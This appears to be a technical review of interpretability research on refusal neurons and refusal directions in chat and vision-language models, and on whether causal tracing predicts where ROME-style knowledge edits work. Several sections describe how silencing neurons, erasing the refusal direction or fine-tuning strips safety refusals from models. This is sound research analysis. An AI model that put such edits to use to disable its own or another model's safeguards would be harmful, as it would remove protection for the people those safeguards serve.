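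Silencing the 50 highest-ranked neurons, or 0.014% of the total, reduced the gap by 64%, while silencing 50 random neurons in the same layers changed it by 0.2%. On 200 new harmful prompts, silencing the same top-ranked neurons reduced the gap by 57%. When Liu and colleagues copied the 50 activations from harmful prompts into harmless ones, the model refused all six harmless prompts they tried. The gap alone would suggest that these neurons are close to a complete refusal mechanism.

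The replies suggest that the edit mostly changed the wording of refusals rather than the decision to refuse. Liu and colleagues report that it changed the format of 80% of replies to 520 harmful prompts from the AdvBench benchmark. In 296 cases, a stock refusal became a warning about harm. Another 96 replies became what they call unclear, and only three complied, all with disclaimers.

In one example, the edit may have changed little besides the wording. Asked for a hacking tutorial, the original model said it was unable to assist, then added that hacking is illegal and unethical. The edited model left out the first sentence and began with a longer version of the second. Neither reply helps a would-be hacker, but a phrase matcher would count the edited model's reply as a lost refusal.

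The 96 unclear replies are more worrying. Some open like the story or article the user asked for, including one titled "The Climate Change Myth". If all 96 counted as compliance, the compliance rate would be 19% instead of 0.6%. But the one "compliant" reply that the paper prints says software for hacking voting systems is illegal, which sounds more like another warning. Small differences in phrasing can also change the label. Seven replies to prompts about suicide moved from "unclear" to "refusal", and in the printed example the main change is from "I am unable to" to "I cannot".

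In a smaller test in the same paper, silencing 50 neurons turns 12 of 14 refusals (86%) into compliance, compared with 0.6% in the larger test. The difference probably arises because the smaller test counted any reply without a stock refusal as compliance. The 14 prompts also came from the set that Liu and colleagues had used to find the neurons, but this can hardly explain so large a difference.

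### Why these neurons affect the form of a refusal

The ranking favours neurons that promote particular words, because it compares each neuron's output directly with the vocabulary vectors of the opening words and does not account for what later layers do with that output. A neuron that detects harm and passes the information on may therefore score close to zero, even if every refusal depends on it. The 50 neurons are nearly all in the last fifth of the layers, where one would expect neurons that choose words.

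The gap also leaves out openings that belong to neither set of words. After a 64% reduction it is still positive on average, which predicts that the edited model will usually refuse in the ordinary way. But many replies begin with a word such as "Hacking", which has become more likely than both "I" and "Sure" without affecting the gap.

Stock refusals thus depend on these neurons, but declining to help mostly does not. Liu and colleagues conclude that safety training adds a thin template over robust warnings learnt in pre-training. Their results fit the idea of a thin template well, but give less support to the idea that the warnings are robust. The warnings survived when 500 neurons were silenced, but with 1,000 silenced the gap changed sign and the paper counts all 14 test prompts as compliance. Showing that the warnings were learnt in pre-training would require a comparison with the base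 model's replies, and the paper reports only a small positive gap in a base model.

A comparison of weights does suggest that safety training did not store refusal in neurons of this kind. Between the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B, all the changes above the researchers' threshold were in attention weights, and none of the 50 neurons they had identified was among the changed parameters. (Smaller changes below the threshold could still matter.)

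A model's first word can change while the rest of its answer stays correct. In a separate experiment on Qwen3.5-2B, Liu and colleagues silenced ten neurons that help the model contradict a user's false statements. When asked to confirm that London is the capital of France, the edited model began with "Yes" instead of "No", but then explained that London is the capital of the United Kingdom and that the French capital is Paris.

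### Other tokens and other models

If the 50 neurons represented a general decision to refuse, the method should find mostly the same neurons regardless of which refusal words define the gap. Reducing the affirmative words from five to two kept 78% to 86% of the neurons. Increasing the refusal words from one to three kept 54%, and using an entirely different refusal word kept only 30%. Liu and colleagues consider this sensitivity appropriate because a different word defines a different circuit, but that implies the circuit is specific to the word. The choice of prompts mattered little, as two random halves of the prompts produced lists that shared 47 of their 50 neurons.

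They also searched separately for the neurons behind each of the first four tokens of "I can't provide", and the resulting lists shared at most five neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, silencing the neurons for "I" made the model comply with none of 16 prompts, while silencing those for a later token made it comply with 14. Measuring only the first token would not have revealed this, because "I can" and "I can't" start with the same word. Silencing all four sets together made the model comply with only one prompt, so the effects of separate edits do not simply add up.

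The effect differs between model families. Silencing 50 neurons lowered the gap by 61% in Qwen3-4B in this comparison, by 39% in both Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, and not at all in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-4. According to Liu and colleagues, Qwen concentrates refusal in a few MLP neurons, Llama spreads it more widely, and some versions of Gemma protect it by how they rescale each layer's output. Across 13 models, the last layer's share of the gap predicted the effect of silencing fairly well ($R^2 = 0.81$).

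Some of these differences may come from the search method. In one test on Llama-3.2-3B, neurons chosen by a gradient method lowered the gap by 49%, while those chosen by perturbation probing lowered it by 34%. The weaker effect in Llama may therefore mean that perturbation probing found the wrong neurons. The same may be true of Gemma, whose rescaling makes the standard importance formula inaccurate, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The figures can also vary widely within one model. Silencing ten neurons in Qwen3-4B lowered the gap by 56% in one test and by 2% in another.

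Two edits can also shrink the gap by similar amounts but produce different replies. Silencing 50 neurons in Llama-3.2-3B turned 5 of 12 refusals into what the paper counts as compliance. Silencing 1,000 turned all 12, but it also damaged the model, and about half of the replies were degraded.

### Safety neurons in vision-language models

Li and colleagues address wording directly in ten vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They first selected neurons whose activity distinguished refused harmful requests from answered safe ones. They then replaced each neuron's activation with its average on safe requests, and kept the neurons for which this lowered the probability of a refusal opening by more than chance, judging by 300 control neurons. To find backup neurons, they silenced the confirmed ones and repeated the search twice.

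The search found 48 to 130 neurons per model, about 0.01% of the total. Silencing them lowered the refusal rate by 9 to 33 percentage points on held-out requests from the same sources, and by 2 to 21 points on a different benchmark, Do-Not-Answer. GPT-4o, which judged the replies, was instructed to count a bare warning as a refusal, so it would have counted most of the changed replies in the Qwen3-4B experiment as refusals too.

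Li and colleagues also divided the fall in judged refusal by the fall in phrase-matched refusal. A ratio near zero means that the model used fewer stock refusal phrases but still refused almost as often, and a ratio near one means that both measures fell by about the same amount. The table shows six of the ten models, with falls in percentage points.

| Model | Judged fall, Do-Not-Answer | Phrase-matched fall, Do-Not-Answer | Ratio, Do-Not-Answer | Ratio, second set of 472 requests |
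|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 21.0 | 22.5 | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16.5 | 28.0 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 8.0 | 17.0 | 0.47 | 1.88 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7.5 | 30.5 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 4.5 | 28.0 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.0 | 23.5 | 0.09 | 0.97 |

Across the ten models, phrase-matched refusal on Do-Not-Answer fell by an average of 24.6 points and judged refusal by 10.1, so a study using only phrase matching would have reported more than twice the effect. The judged drop can also be the larger one, because a model can stop giving refusals that never contained a listed phrase, or can keep the apology and then help.

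On the second set of requests, the ratios ran from 0.09 to 1.88. Li and colleagues conclude that the edit affected the decision itself in the eight of ten models with ratios of 0.37 or more. That cut-off is generous, because at 0.37 judged refusal has fallen by little more than a third as much as the stock phrases. The ratio can also depend on the requests, since Gemma-4-31B scored 0.09 on one set and 0.97 on the other.

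Still, a change in wording cannot explain all the results. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the judged refusal rate for direct harmful requests, averaged over several kinds of accompanying image, fell from 93% to 6%, while MMLU accuracy stayed at about 51%. In Qwen3.5-9B, the same rate fell only from 98% to 90%. The search had selected neurons in both models by their effect on the first token, but those neurons evidently affected whether Qwen3-VL-2B helped, while in Qwen3.5-9B they mainly affected how the model declined.

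The researchers ran a similar search for neurons that respond to harmful images and found between zero and nine per model. Silencing these neurons lowered refusal by up to 40 points on images from the same collection, but by less than 4 points on other images in seven of the eight models that had any. A judge would have confirmed the first effect as a real change in behaviour, but the test on new images was still needed to show how narrow it was.

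### Recognizing harm without refusing

An edit that makes a model comply may leave its recognition of harm intact. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the chat template, just before the reply. For harmful requests that the model accepted, activations at the end of the request tended to resemble those for other harmful requests, while activations at the end of the template resembled those for other accepted requests.

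The researchers derived a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction from these two positions. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests. To distinguish their effects, the researchers appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

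The first result is stronger, because there is no obvious reason why a signal that merely promoted refusal would produce "Certainly". The second is ambiguous, because "No" is itself a refusal-like word, and the refusal direction might make it more likely regardless of how the model judges the request. When a reader raised a similar point under an online summary of the work, the researchers replied that they measure refusal by matching text, and that the direction may simply elicit refusal tokens rather than a true decision to decline.

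Other work suggests that recognizing harm contributes to refusal. Yeo and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a sum of many separate features. Suppressing harm-related features also suppressed refusal features, at a rate of 0.48 in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.05 for random features. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 0.51 and 0.19. According to *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026), base models already distinguish harmful prompts, but the MLPs in chat models write refusal more strongly. The separation between harm recognition and refusal is easy to overstate. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) withdrew an earlier claim of such a separation after finding that harmless prompts with alarming words had inflated it.

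An edit can reduce refusal with or without damaging the model's understanding of harm. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) erased the refusal direction in OLMo-3-7B. Refusal fell from 25% to zero, while the moral judgement score barely moved, from 0.75 to 0.73. Orgad and colleagues also reduced refusal in Qwen2.5-14B, but the weights they deleted had helped the model explain why requests were harmful, so the edit damaged its understanding of harm too.

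### A test that separates the explanations

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, provide the best template for such a test. They trained simple classifiers called linear probes to distinguish harmful from harmless requests using the activations of eight chat models. They then froze the probes and applied them to 138 fine-tuned versions of those models. Freezing matters because a newly trained probe could find the information even if fine-tuning had moved it to a part of the activations that the rest of the model doesn't use.

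Separation is the difference between a probe's average scores on harmful and harmless requests, divided by the spread of the scores. Retention is the separation after fine-tuning divided by the separation before, so 1 means no change. A judge model sorted the replies into refusals, deflections, compliance and incoherent text. In the table, which gives median retention, "weakened refusal" means that compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. This happened in 84 of the fine-tuned models.

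| Probe | End of request, refusal weakened | End of request, refusal kept | End of template, refusal weakened | End of template, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Retrained on each model | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen, requests from new sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Frozen, for length of request instead of harm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

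The frozen probes worked as well as before at the end of the request, even in a model that complied with 92% of harmful requests. At the end of the template, separation fell sharply where refusal had weakened, and most for the requests the model went on to answer. The last row shows that fine-tuning disturbs this position in general, but the harm signal followed the loss of refusal much more closely than the length signal did. The probes were less accurate from the start on requests from new sources, and they lost some separation there even at the end of the request, so recognition of harm may have weakened somewhat.

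These were ordinary fine-tuned models, not minimal edits, but the same test would suit an edited model. A researcher would train the probes before the edit, freeze them, and combine their results with labels for complete replies and a direct question about whether each request is harmful. The likely explanations predict different results:

| What the edit damaged | Replies | Frozen probe at end of request | Answer to the direct question |
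|---|---|---|---|
| The stock wording | Decline in other words | Unchanged | Correct |
| The link from recognition to refusal | Help | Unchanged | Correct |
| Recognition of harm | Help | Weaker | Often wrong |
| General competence | Incoherent | Unpredictable | Incoherent |

The direct question should have two versions, one where "Yes" means harmful and one where "Yes" means harmless. Otherwise, an edit that only makes the model favour "Yes" or "No" could look like a change of judgement.

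To test whether an edit damaged recognition, the probe has to read a later layer than the one edited, because an edit cannot affect the layers before it. A probe in the middle of Qwen3-4B would give the same reading however many of the last layers' neurons a researcher silenced. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the model uses the information the probe reads. Showing that would require an intervention, such as weakening the harm signal in the unedited model and checking whether it then complies.

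## Whether causal tracing predicts where knowledge edits work

The most thorough tests of the link between locating a behaviour and editing it use facts, such as which city a landmark is in. Facts suit these tests because the answers are short and a researcher can replace a true answer with a false one, then check whether the model repeats the false one. Much of this work combines causal tracing, which looks for the activations that carry a fact, with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which rewrites the fact in the weights of one layer. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, ROME should work best there.

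### Tracing one fact through a model

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced both techniques. Their example is the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a model should complete with "Seattle". Causal tracing runs the model on this prompt three times. In the clean run, the researcher saves every activation. In the noised run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer, so the model can no longer tell which landmark the sentence is about and "Seattle" becomes unlikely. The restored run has the same noise, but at one token and one layer the researcher puts back the activation from the clean run and lets the later layers compute as usual. The effect of that activation is

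$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noised}}(\text{Seattle})$$

For a nearly identical prompt, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the noised run. If restoring one activation raised the probability to 0.4, the effect of restoring it would be 0.399. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that tests whether restoring an activation is enough to bring the answer back, not whether the answer depends on it.

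Meng and colleagues averaged the effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at the last token of the subject ("Needle" in the example) recovered up to 8.7 points, at layer 15. Restoring only the MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring only the attention outputs recovered up to 1.6. They also found large effects in the last layers at the end of the prompt, as expected, because any information that determines the next word has to reach that point.

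Based on these results, they proposed that MLPs in the middle layers detect the subject at its last token and add stored information about it to the residual stream, and that attention in later layers carries the relevant part to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

### How ROME writes a new fact into a matrix

An MLP has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a simple nonlinear function, determines how strongly each hidden unit responds, and the second turns those responses into the MLP's output. ROME treats the second matrix, $W$, as a store of associations. The hidden responses to "Space Needle" are a key $k_*$, and the output $Wk_*$ is the corresponding value. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, the edit has to change $W$ so that the same key produces a new value $v_*$.

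Meng and colleagues obtain the key by averaging the hidden responses at the last subject token over a set of short texts that end with the subject. To find the value, they keep the weights fixed and optimize an output vector so that the model answers "Paris". They also penalize changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", which is meant to keep it treating the Space Needle as a tower.

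Many changes $\Delta$ to the matrix would make the key return the new value. ROME chooses the one that least disturbs the matrix's output on ordinary text. If the columns of $K$ are keys collected from Wikipedia, and $C = KK^\top$, the problem is

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \lVert \Delta K\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (W+\Delta)\,k_* = v_*$$

and its solution is

$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

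Multiplying $\Delta$ by $k_*$ gives $v_* - Wk_*$, the difference between the new value and the old one. The edit has rank one, like the smallest edit in the two-by-two example, but it uses $C^{-1}k_*$ in place of the input vector. This makes the edit respond mainly to the parts of the key that are rare in ordinary text.

Suppose the key is $(1, 1)$ and the first component is common in ordinary text while the second is rare, so that $C$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The smallest-norm edit responds to both components equally, so the common input $(1, 0)$ receives 50% of the change meant for the key. ROME's edit weights the components by about 0.01 and 0.99, so the same input receives only 1% of the change. However, the norm of ROME's edit is 40% larger, and the rare input $(0, 1)$ receives 99% of the change instead of 50%.

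A successor to ROME called MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.

### The case that editing confirmed the trace

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 facts, each with a false replacement. After the edit, GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one for all the edited facts and for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was still more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also changed all the target facts, but it lowered the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%.

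They then applied ROME at different layers and token positions. It worked best at the subject's last token, and the edits carried over to rephrased prompts best around layer 18, one of the middle layers that tracing had identified. They took this as evidence of an accurate understanding "not only of where factual associations are stored, but also how".

The argument is based on two averages, one of tracing effects and one of edit success, that both peak in the middle layers. But middle layers might be good places to edit regardless of where a particular fact is stored, because by then the model has combined the words of the subject's name and still has enough layers left to use a new value. Separating these explanations requires looking at individual facts. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, each fact should be easiest to edit at the layer it traces to, whether that is layer 5 or layer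 17.

### The test on individual facts

Hase and colleagues made this comparison in GPT-J, which has six billion parameters and 28 layers. They took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that the model completed correctly. ROME normally edits GPT-J at layer 6, but many of these facts had their largest tracing effects elsewhere, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

They edited each fact at nine different layers. Their measure of success is the rise in the probability of the false answer as a share of the largest possible rise:

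$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{false answer}) - P_{\text{before}}(\text{false answer})}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(\text{false answer})}$$

They scaled the tracing effect in a similar way, so that 1 means the restored activations brought back the answer completely. They measured each effect by restoring the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers together, because restoring one layer at a time has smaller effects.

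At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. Facts with a stronger trace at that layer were, if anything, slightly harder to rewrite there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to the scores from all the layers together:

| Information used to predict the rewrite score | Share of variance explained |
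|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Choice of layer and tracing effect | 94.8% |

Once one knows which layer the edit changed, the trace adds 0.1 percentage points.

Most of the 94.7% probably comes from a single layer. ROME's average score was above 0.96 at every layer tested except the last. If eight layers scored 0.98 and the last scored zero, their standard deviation would be about 0.31, close to the value of about 0.32 implied by the paper's error figures. ROME would also be expected to fail at the last layer, because no attention layer remains to carry the new value from the subject to the end of the prompt. The regression therefore mostly reflects ROME's failure at layer 28 and success at the other layers tested, which leaves very little variation for tracing to predict.

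This makes the correlation of −0.13 less striking, since it reflects small differences among edits that nearly all succeeded. But it doesn't help the original argument. If an edit succeeds at almost every layer, including layers where tracing finds little of the fact, then success at the traced layer can't confirm that tracing found where the fact is stored.

The result also held for outcomes with more room to vary. When Hase and colleagues measured success on rephrased prompts, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%. They also found no useful relationship when they repeated the analysis with GPT-2 XL, with another set of facts, and with a locating method that sets activations to zero. The result was the same for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, which counts against the explanation that GPT-J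 spreads each fact over so many layers that any edit hits part of it.

### Four other editing problems

Replacing a fact with a falsehood is not quite the reverse of what tracing does, so Hase and colleagues tried four variants of the task. They edited either one layer or five neighbouring layers, using ROME, MEMIT and constrained fine-tuning, which limits how much any single weight can change. For each task, the table gives the method for which tracing helped most.

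| Task | What the edit has to achieve | Method | Variance explained by layer | By layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | A chosen false answer | Constrained fine-tuning, five layers | 77.5% | 77.7% |
| Tracing reversal | The answer that the model gave in the noised run | ROME | 29.4% | 31.0% |
| Fact erasure | A lower probability for the true answer | Constrained fine-tuning, one layer | 64.3% | 64.6% |
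| Fact amplification | A higher probability for the true answer | Constrained fine-tuning, five layers | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| Fact forcing | The true answer even when the subject is noised | Constrained fine-tuning, five layers | 63.4% | 66.6% |

Fact forcing has little practical use, but it is in the list because it uses the same noised input and target as causal tracing. Tracing helped most there, but by only 3.2 points, and always editing an early or middle layer would still have worked better than using the traces to choose a layer.

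The result for fact erasure is perhaps the most surprising, because knowing where a fact is stored should help someone delete it. It also rules out a simple defence of tracing, that inserting a new fact need not involve the place where the old one was stored.

### Two different questions

Hase and colleagues think that causal tracing and editing measure different things, not that tracing is wrong. Tracing shows which activations carry information about a fact while the model processes a prompt, whereas editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the model's output. If they are right, an edit that works at the traced location is not evidence for the trace, and they note that many other studies of language models have used edits as such evidence.

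To explain how an edit can work at a layer that does not seem to hold the fact, they suggest that information builds up gradually across layers and that one strong change can override what several others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is close to what Meng and colleagues had conjectured about the middle layers. But if any middle layer could hold the fact, a successful edit at one of them is what we should expect whether or not the model had stored the fact there. (A new value might also act through a dormant pathway, a route that the unedited model does not use for this purpose.)

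Work on reversing edits gives some support to the idea of overriding. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) splits an edited matrix into rank-one pieces and deletes the largest ones, without needing to know what the edit was. In GPT-2 XL, deleting the top 11 pieces brought back the original answer in 94.5% of cases. The best results were 80% for GPT-J and Llama 3 and 63% for Qwen2.5. The return of the old answer is unsurprising when something ROME added is removed, so the direction of the edited matrix's largest piece is more informative. In GPT-2 XL, that piece pointed almost exactly the same way as ROME's change, with a cosine of 0.98. The change was bigger than anything training had put in the matrix, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of correcting one entry in a store. In Llama 3 the cosine for the largest piece was only 0.20, so the point applies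 mainly to the older models.

An edit may also reveal more about the new behaviour than about the old one. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) made MEMIT edits to Gemma-2-2B and looked for features (interpretable units in an approximation of the model's MLPs) that became active or inactive as a result. They then patched these features in the unedited model, using 24 edits. Features that had become active raised the new answer's logit by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for an equal number of features chosen for their influence on that answer. Features that had become inactive were no better than the comparison set at suppressing the old answer, with falls of 42.4 and 41.3. When they first filtered out features that also changed on unrelated prompts, the comparison set did better, with a fall of 35.3 compared with 24.8.

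### What averaged traces do predict

Hase and colleagues concede that causal tracing led to one useful discovery about editing. It drew attention to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average when it targets that token rather than others. They add that a comparison for individual facts would be stronger evidence even for this claim.

Averaged traces sometimes predict the best layers to edit too. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares tracing effects with edit success in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the correlation between the two across layers was 0.98. In Dream, it was only 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where the traces had faded. In both models, gradient-based attribution and removing MLPs gave nearly the same locations as causal tracing. Three methods of locating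 a fact can therefore agree and still be a poor guide to where edits work.

For practical purposes, it may be enough to find one good layer and use it for every fact. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited each fact in five datasets at every layer of three models. They compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for the whole dataset. The single layer usually did almost as well. The dataset WikiBio, where edits fail more often, shows the differences best:

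| Share of the edit reproduced, WikiBio | GPT-2 XL | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer for each fact | 0.890 | 0.930 |
| Best single layer | 0.826 | 0.854 |
| Layer chosen by causal tracing | 0.689 | 0.682 |

The best single layer has an advantage in this table because Datta and colleagues chose it using the same facts, though they report that layers chosen on other data also worked well. These results avoid the problem of uniformly high scores in GPT-J, and the layer from causal tracing still did clearly worse. Datta and colleagues got better results by using gradients for the old and new answers to choose the layer. That makes sense because an editor needs to know how strongly changing a layer would affect the output, not where the model stores the fact.

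### Choosing sites by what they compute

The strongest evidence that locating a fact can improve an edit comes from Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They argue that causal tracing and attribution patching measure only effects on the output, so they favour the components that extract and format an answer. Editing those components may leave the knowledge intact, so that another prompt could still retrieve it. They instead searched for the layers that look up the fact.

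One of their datasets links 1,567 athletes to their sports. They trained probes to read an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and chose the MLPs in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. For other facts, they first found the components that write the answer directly to the output, then the MLPs that supply those components. They then fine-tuned the chosen parts so that the model would give new answers, and did the same with an equal number of parameters chosen by causal tracing, by attribution patching or at random.

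The differences appeared when Guo and colleagues switched to multiple-choice questions about the edited athletes. Models edited in the lookup layers gave the new answer more often than the others, by a margin of more than 40%. They also retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. Models edited at sites chosen by causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten answers, while models edited in the lookup layers recovered about 20%.

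These advantages are real, but they did not appear in every test. When the task was to change every player of one sport to golf, edits at all the sites worked about equally well. Retraining was informative for only one of the tasks, because in the others the models relearnt either too easily or not at all. Guo and colleagues also found that probes could still detect the old sport in the early layers after most edits, but not after edits to the lookup layers. This evidence is weaker than the rest because they had used the same kind of probe to choose those layers.

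Guo and colleagues' findings are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who mainly tested whether an edit changes the answer to the prompt it was made for. An edit to nearly any layer can do this. Guo and colleagues tested whether the change survives a new format and further training, and where the edit is made seems to affect that. They also chose one set of layers for a group of facts, so their work leaves open whether a trace for a single fact can show where to edit it.

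### Facts that researchers planted themselves

In all these studies, nobody knows where the facts are stored. If a trace fails to predict where edits work, the trace may be wrong, or the location of a fact may not determine where edits work. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) separated these possibilities in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* by planting facts in known places. They taught Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B about fictitious authors while allowing only a random 10% of the MLP neurons' output vectors to change. They then tried to remove this knowledge by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

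Knowing the right place to edit made no detectable difference to the results. Across four removal methods, two models and two measures of the balance between forgetting and retention, the smallest p-value was above 0.3. Each comparison used only five random seeds, so the experiment could have missed small benefits. Still, it suggests that more accurate tracing would not have predicted edit success either.

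Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) take a more favourable view of localization in *LACUNA*, which uses a similar design. They planted invented people's personal details in known, scattered weights of two OLMo models, then measured whether removal methods changed those weights more than others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, no existing method scored above 0.515, although the best of them suppressed the details almost completely. A method given the weights to change scored 0.915. After further training on other people's details, the models edited with this method leaked the fewest of the removed addresses. For phone numbers and driver's licences, however, the method was no more resistant to further training than the best existing one.

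Lee and colleagues applied the same removal methods in the right and the wrong place, but did not test whether the knowledge came back. Boglioni and colleagues did test this, but compared methods that differ in their training objective as well as in the weights they change. An experiment that applied one method in both places and then retrained the model would settle the question. For now, the most plausible reading is that location matters little for suppressing a fact and more for keeping it suppressed. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) supports this reading. It found that existing removal methods hardly alter the parameter vectors that encode a concept, whereas ablating those vectors directly removes the knowledge and makes it harder to recover with hostile prompts.

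### From facts to refusal

As with facts, if an edit at the layer that causal tracing identifies stops refusals, this confirms the location only if edits elsewhere work less well. Because agreement between averages is not enough, it would also help to compare individual cases, as Hase and colleagues did, and check whether an edit at a layer most affects the requests with the strongest trace there.

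A successful edit may be even weaker evidence of location for refusal than for facts. An edit that makes a model say the Space Needle is in Paris has to supply a specific answer that the model would not otherwise give. But the model can already write helpful replies, so an edit only has to disrupt some part of the process that produces a refusal. More kinds of edits should therefore succeed, in more places. The nearest equivalent among the tasks above is fact erasure, where tracing added at most 0.3 points.

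Other parts of the research on facts are harder to apply to refusal. Causal tracing relies on a fact having a subject, so that noise on a few tokens removes the relevant information and leaves the rest of the prompt readable. But whether a request is harmful often depends on how its words combine. Noise on "witness" in "How do I get rid of a witness?" might stop the refusal because it hides the threat to a person, or because it makes the question unintelligible. Patching from a matched harmless request avoids some of this ambiguity.

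The edits themselves differ too. ROME's change responds to one key, so it can alter one fact and spare the others. Refusal is a single behaviour that many different requests set off, and an edit tied to the key for one request would probably leave most refusals in place. Erasing the refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues did, avoids this problem. If $r$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, the edited matrix is

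$$PW = W - r\,(W^\top r)^\top$$

This is also a rank-one edit to each matrix. ROME picks a row vector that singles out one subject, but here the row vector comes from the matrix itself and responds to any input that would have produced output along $r$, whatever the request. The edit's success on many requests therefore shows that they share an output direction, but not that the model stores refusal in any particular matrix.

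We also don't know whether refusal is organized like a fact. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) notes that editing research has concentrated on facts because they are convenient to test, and that the patterns it found may not generalize. Even closely related kinds of knowledge can differ. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules in GPT-J and found that formulas and verbal descriptions had their largest effects in layers 2 to 4, while particular instances of the same rules had theirs in layers 13 to 15. A model's responses to an explicit category of harm and to a concrete request might differ in the same way.

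The benefit of localization may also depend on whether a task relies on attention or MLPs. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) located the components that a model used for a task, trained only those, and compared the result with training an equal number of random components. For arithmetic, training the located components had no clear advantage. For removing knowledge of biology, which mostly involves MLPs, it beat training random ones by 2.0 points on forgetting and 1.6 on retaining other abilities. For removing the skill of continuing repeated patterns, which relies on attention, the gains were only 0.3 and 0.8 points. The researchers explain this difference by showing that attention components change their roles more during training than MLPs do. All these gains are small, and none of the tasks involved refusal. But refusal can depend heavily on attention heads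 in some models and on MLPs in others, so the benefits of localization for facts may not extend to every chat model.

Refusal is in one respect easier to study than factual knowledge, because a researcher can compare a chat model with its base version to check whether safety training changed the weights at a proposed site. This is rarely possible for a natural fact, because models learn most facts during pre-training, mixed in with everything else. The retraining test of Guo and colleagues could also be applied to refusal. After an edit that removes refusal, a researcher could retrain the model to refuse a few kinds of harmful request and check whether it also resumes refusing the others. If it did so after very little training, the edit had probably left most of what refusal requires in place.

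## How an edit can work through a part the model does not use

ROME can rewrite a fact at almost any layer, including layers where causal tracing finds little of it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) offer an explanation in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* A change inside an MLP can open a dormant pathway, a route that could affect the output but normally carries no signal. They showed this first for interventions on activations, then for rank-one weight edits. A refusal edit that worked this way would reveal little about how the unedited model refuses.

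### How a signal crosses from one direction to another

An MLP has far more hidden units than outputs. In GPT-2 Small, 3,072 hidden units feed 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer have no effect on anything later. Activity along these disconnected directions can still vary with the input. Other directions, called dormant, would affect the output if activity along them changed, but it stays constant on ordinary inputs.

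Patching a direction with its value from another run has no effect if the direction is disconnected, because the output does not depend on it, or if it is dormant, because its value is the same in both runs. But patching a direction halfway between a disconnected one and a dormant one can have a large effect.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network. For an input $x$, its three hidden numbers are $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is zero times the first plus twice the second plus the third, which equals $x$. The first number is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. On input 1 the hidden numbers are $h = (1, 0, 1)$, and on input 5 they are $h' = (5, 0, 5)$. Patching from the second run into the first along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ gives

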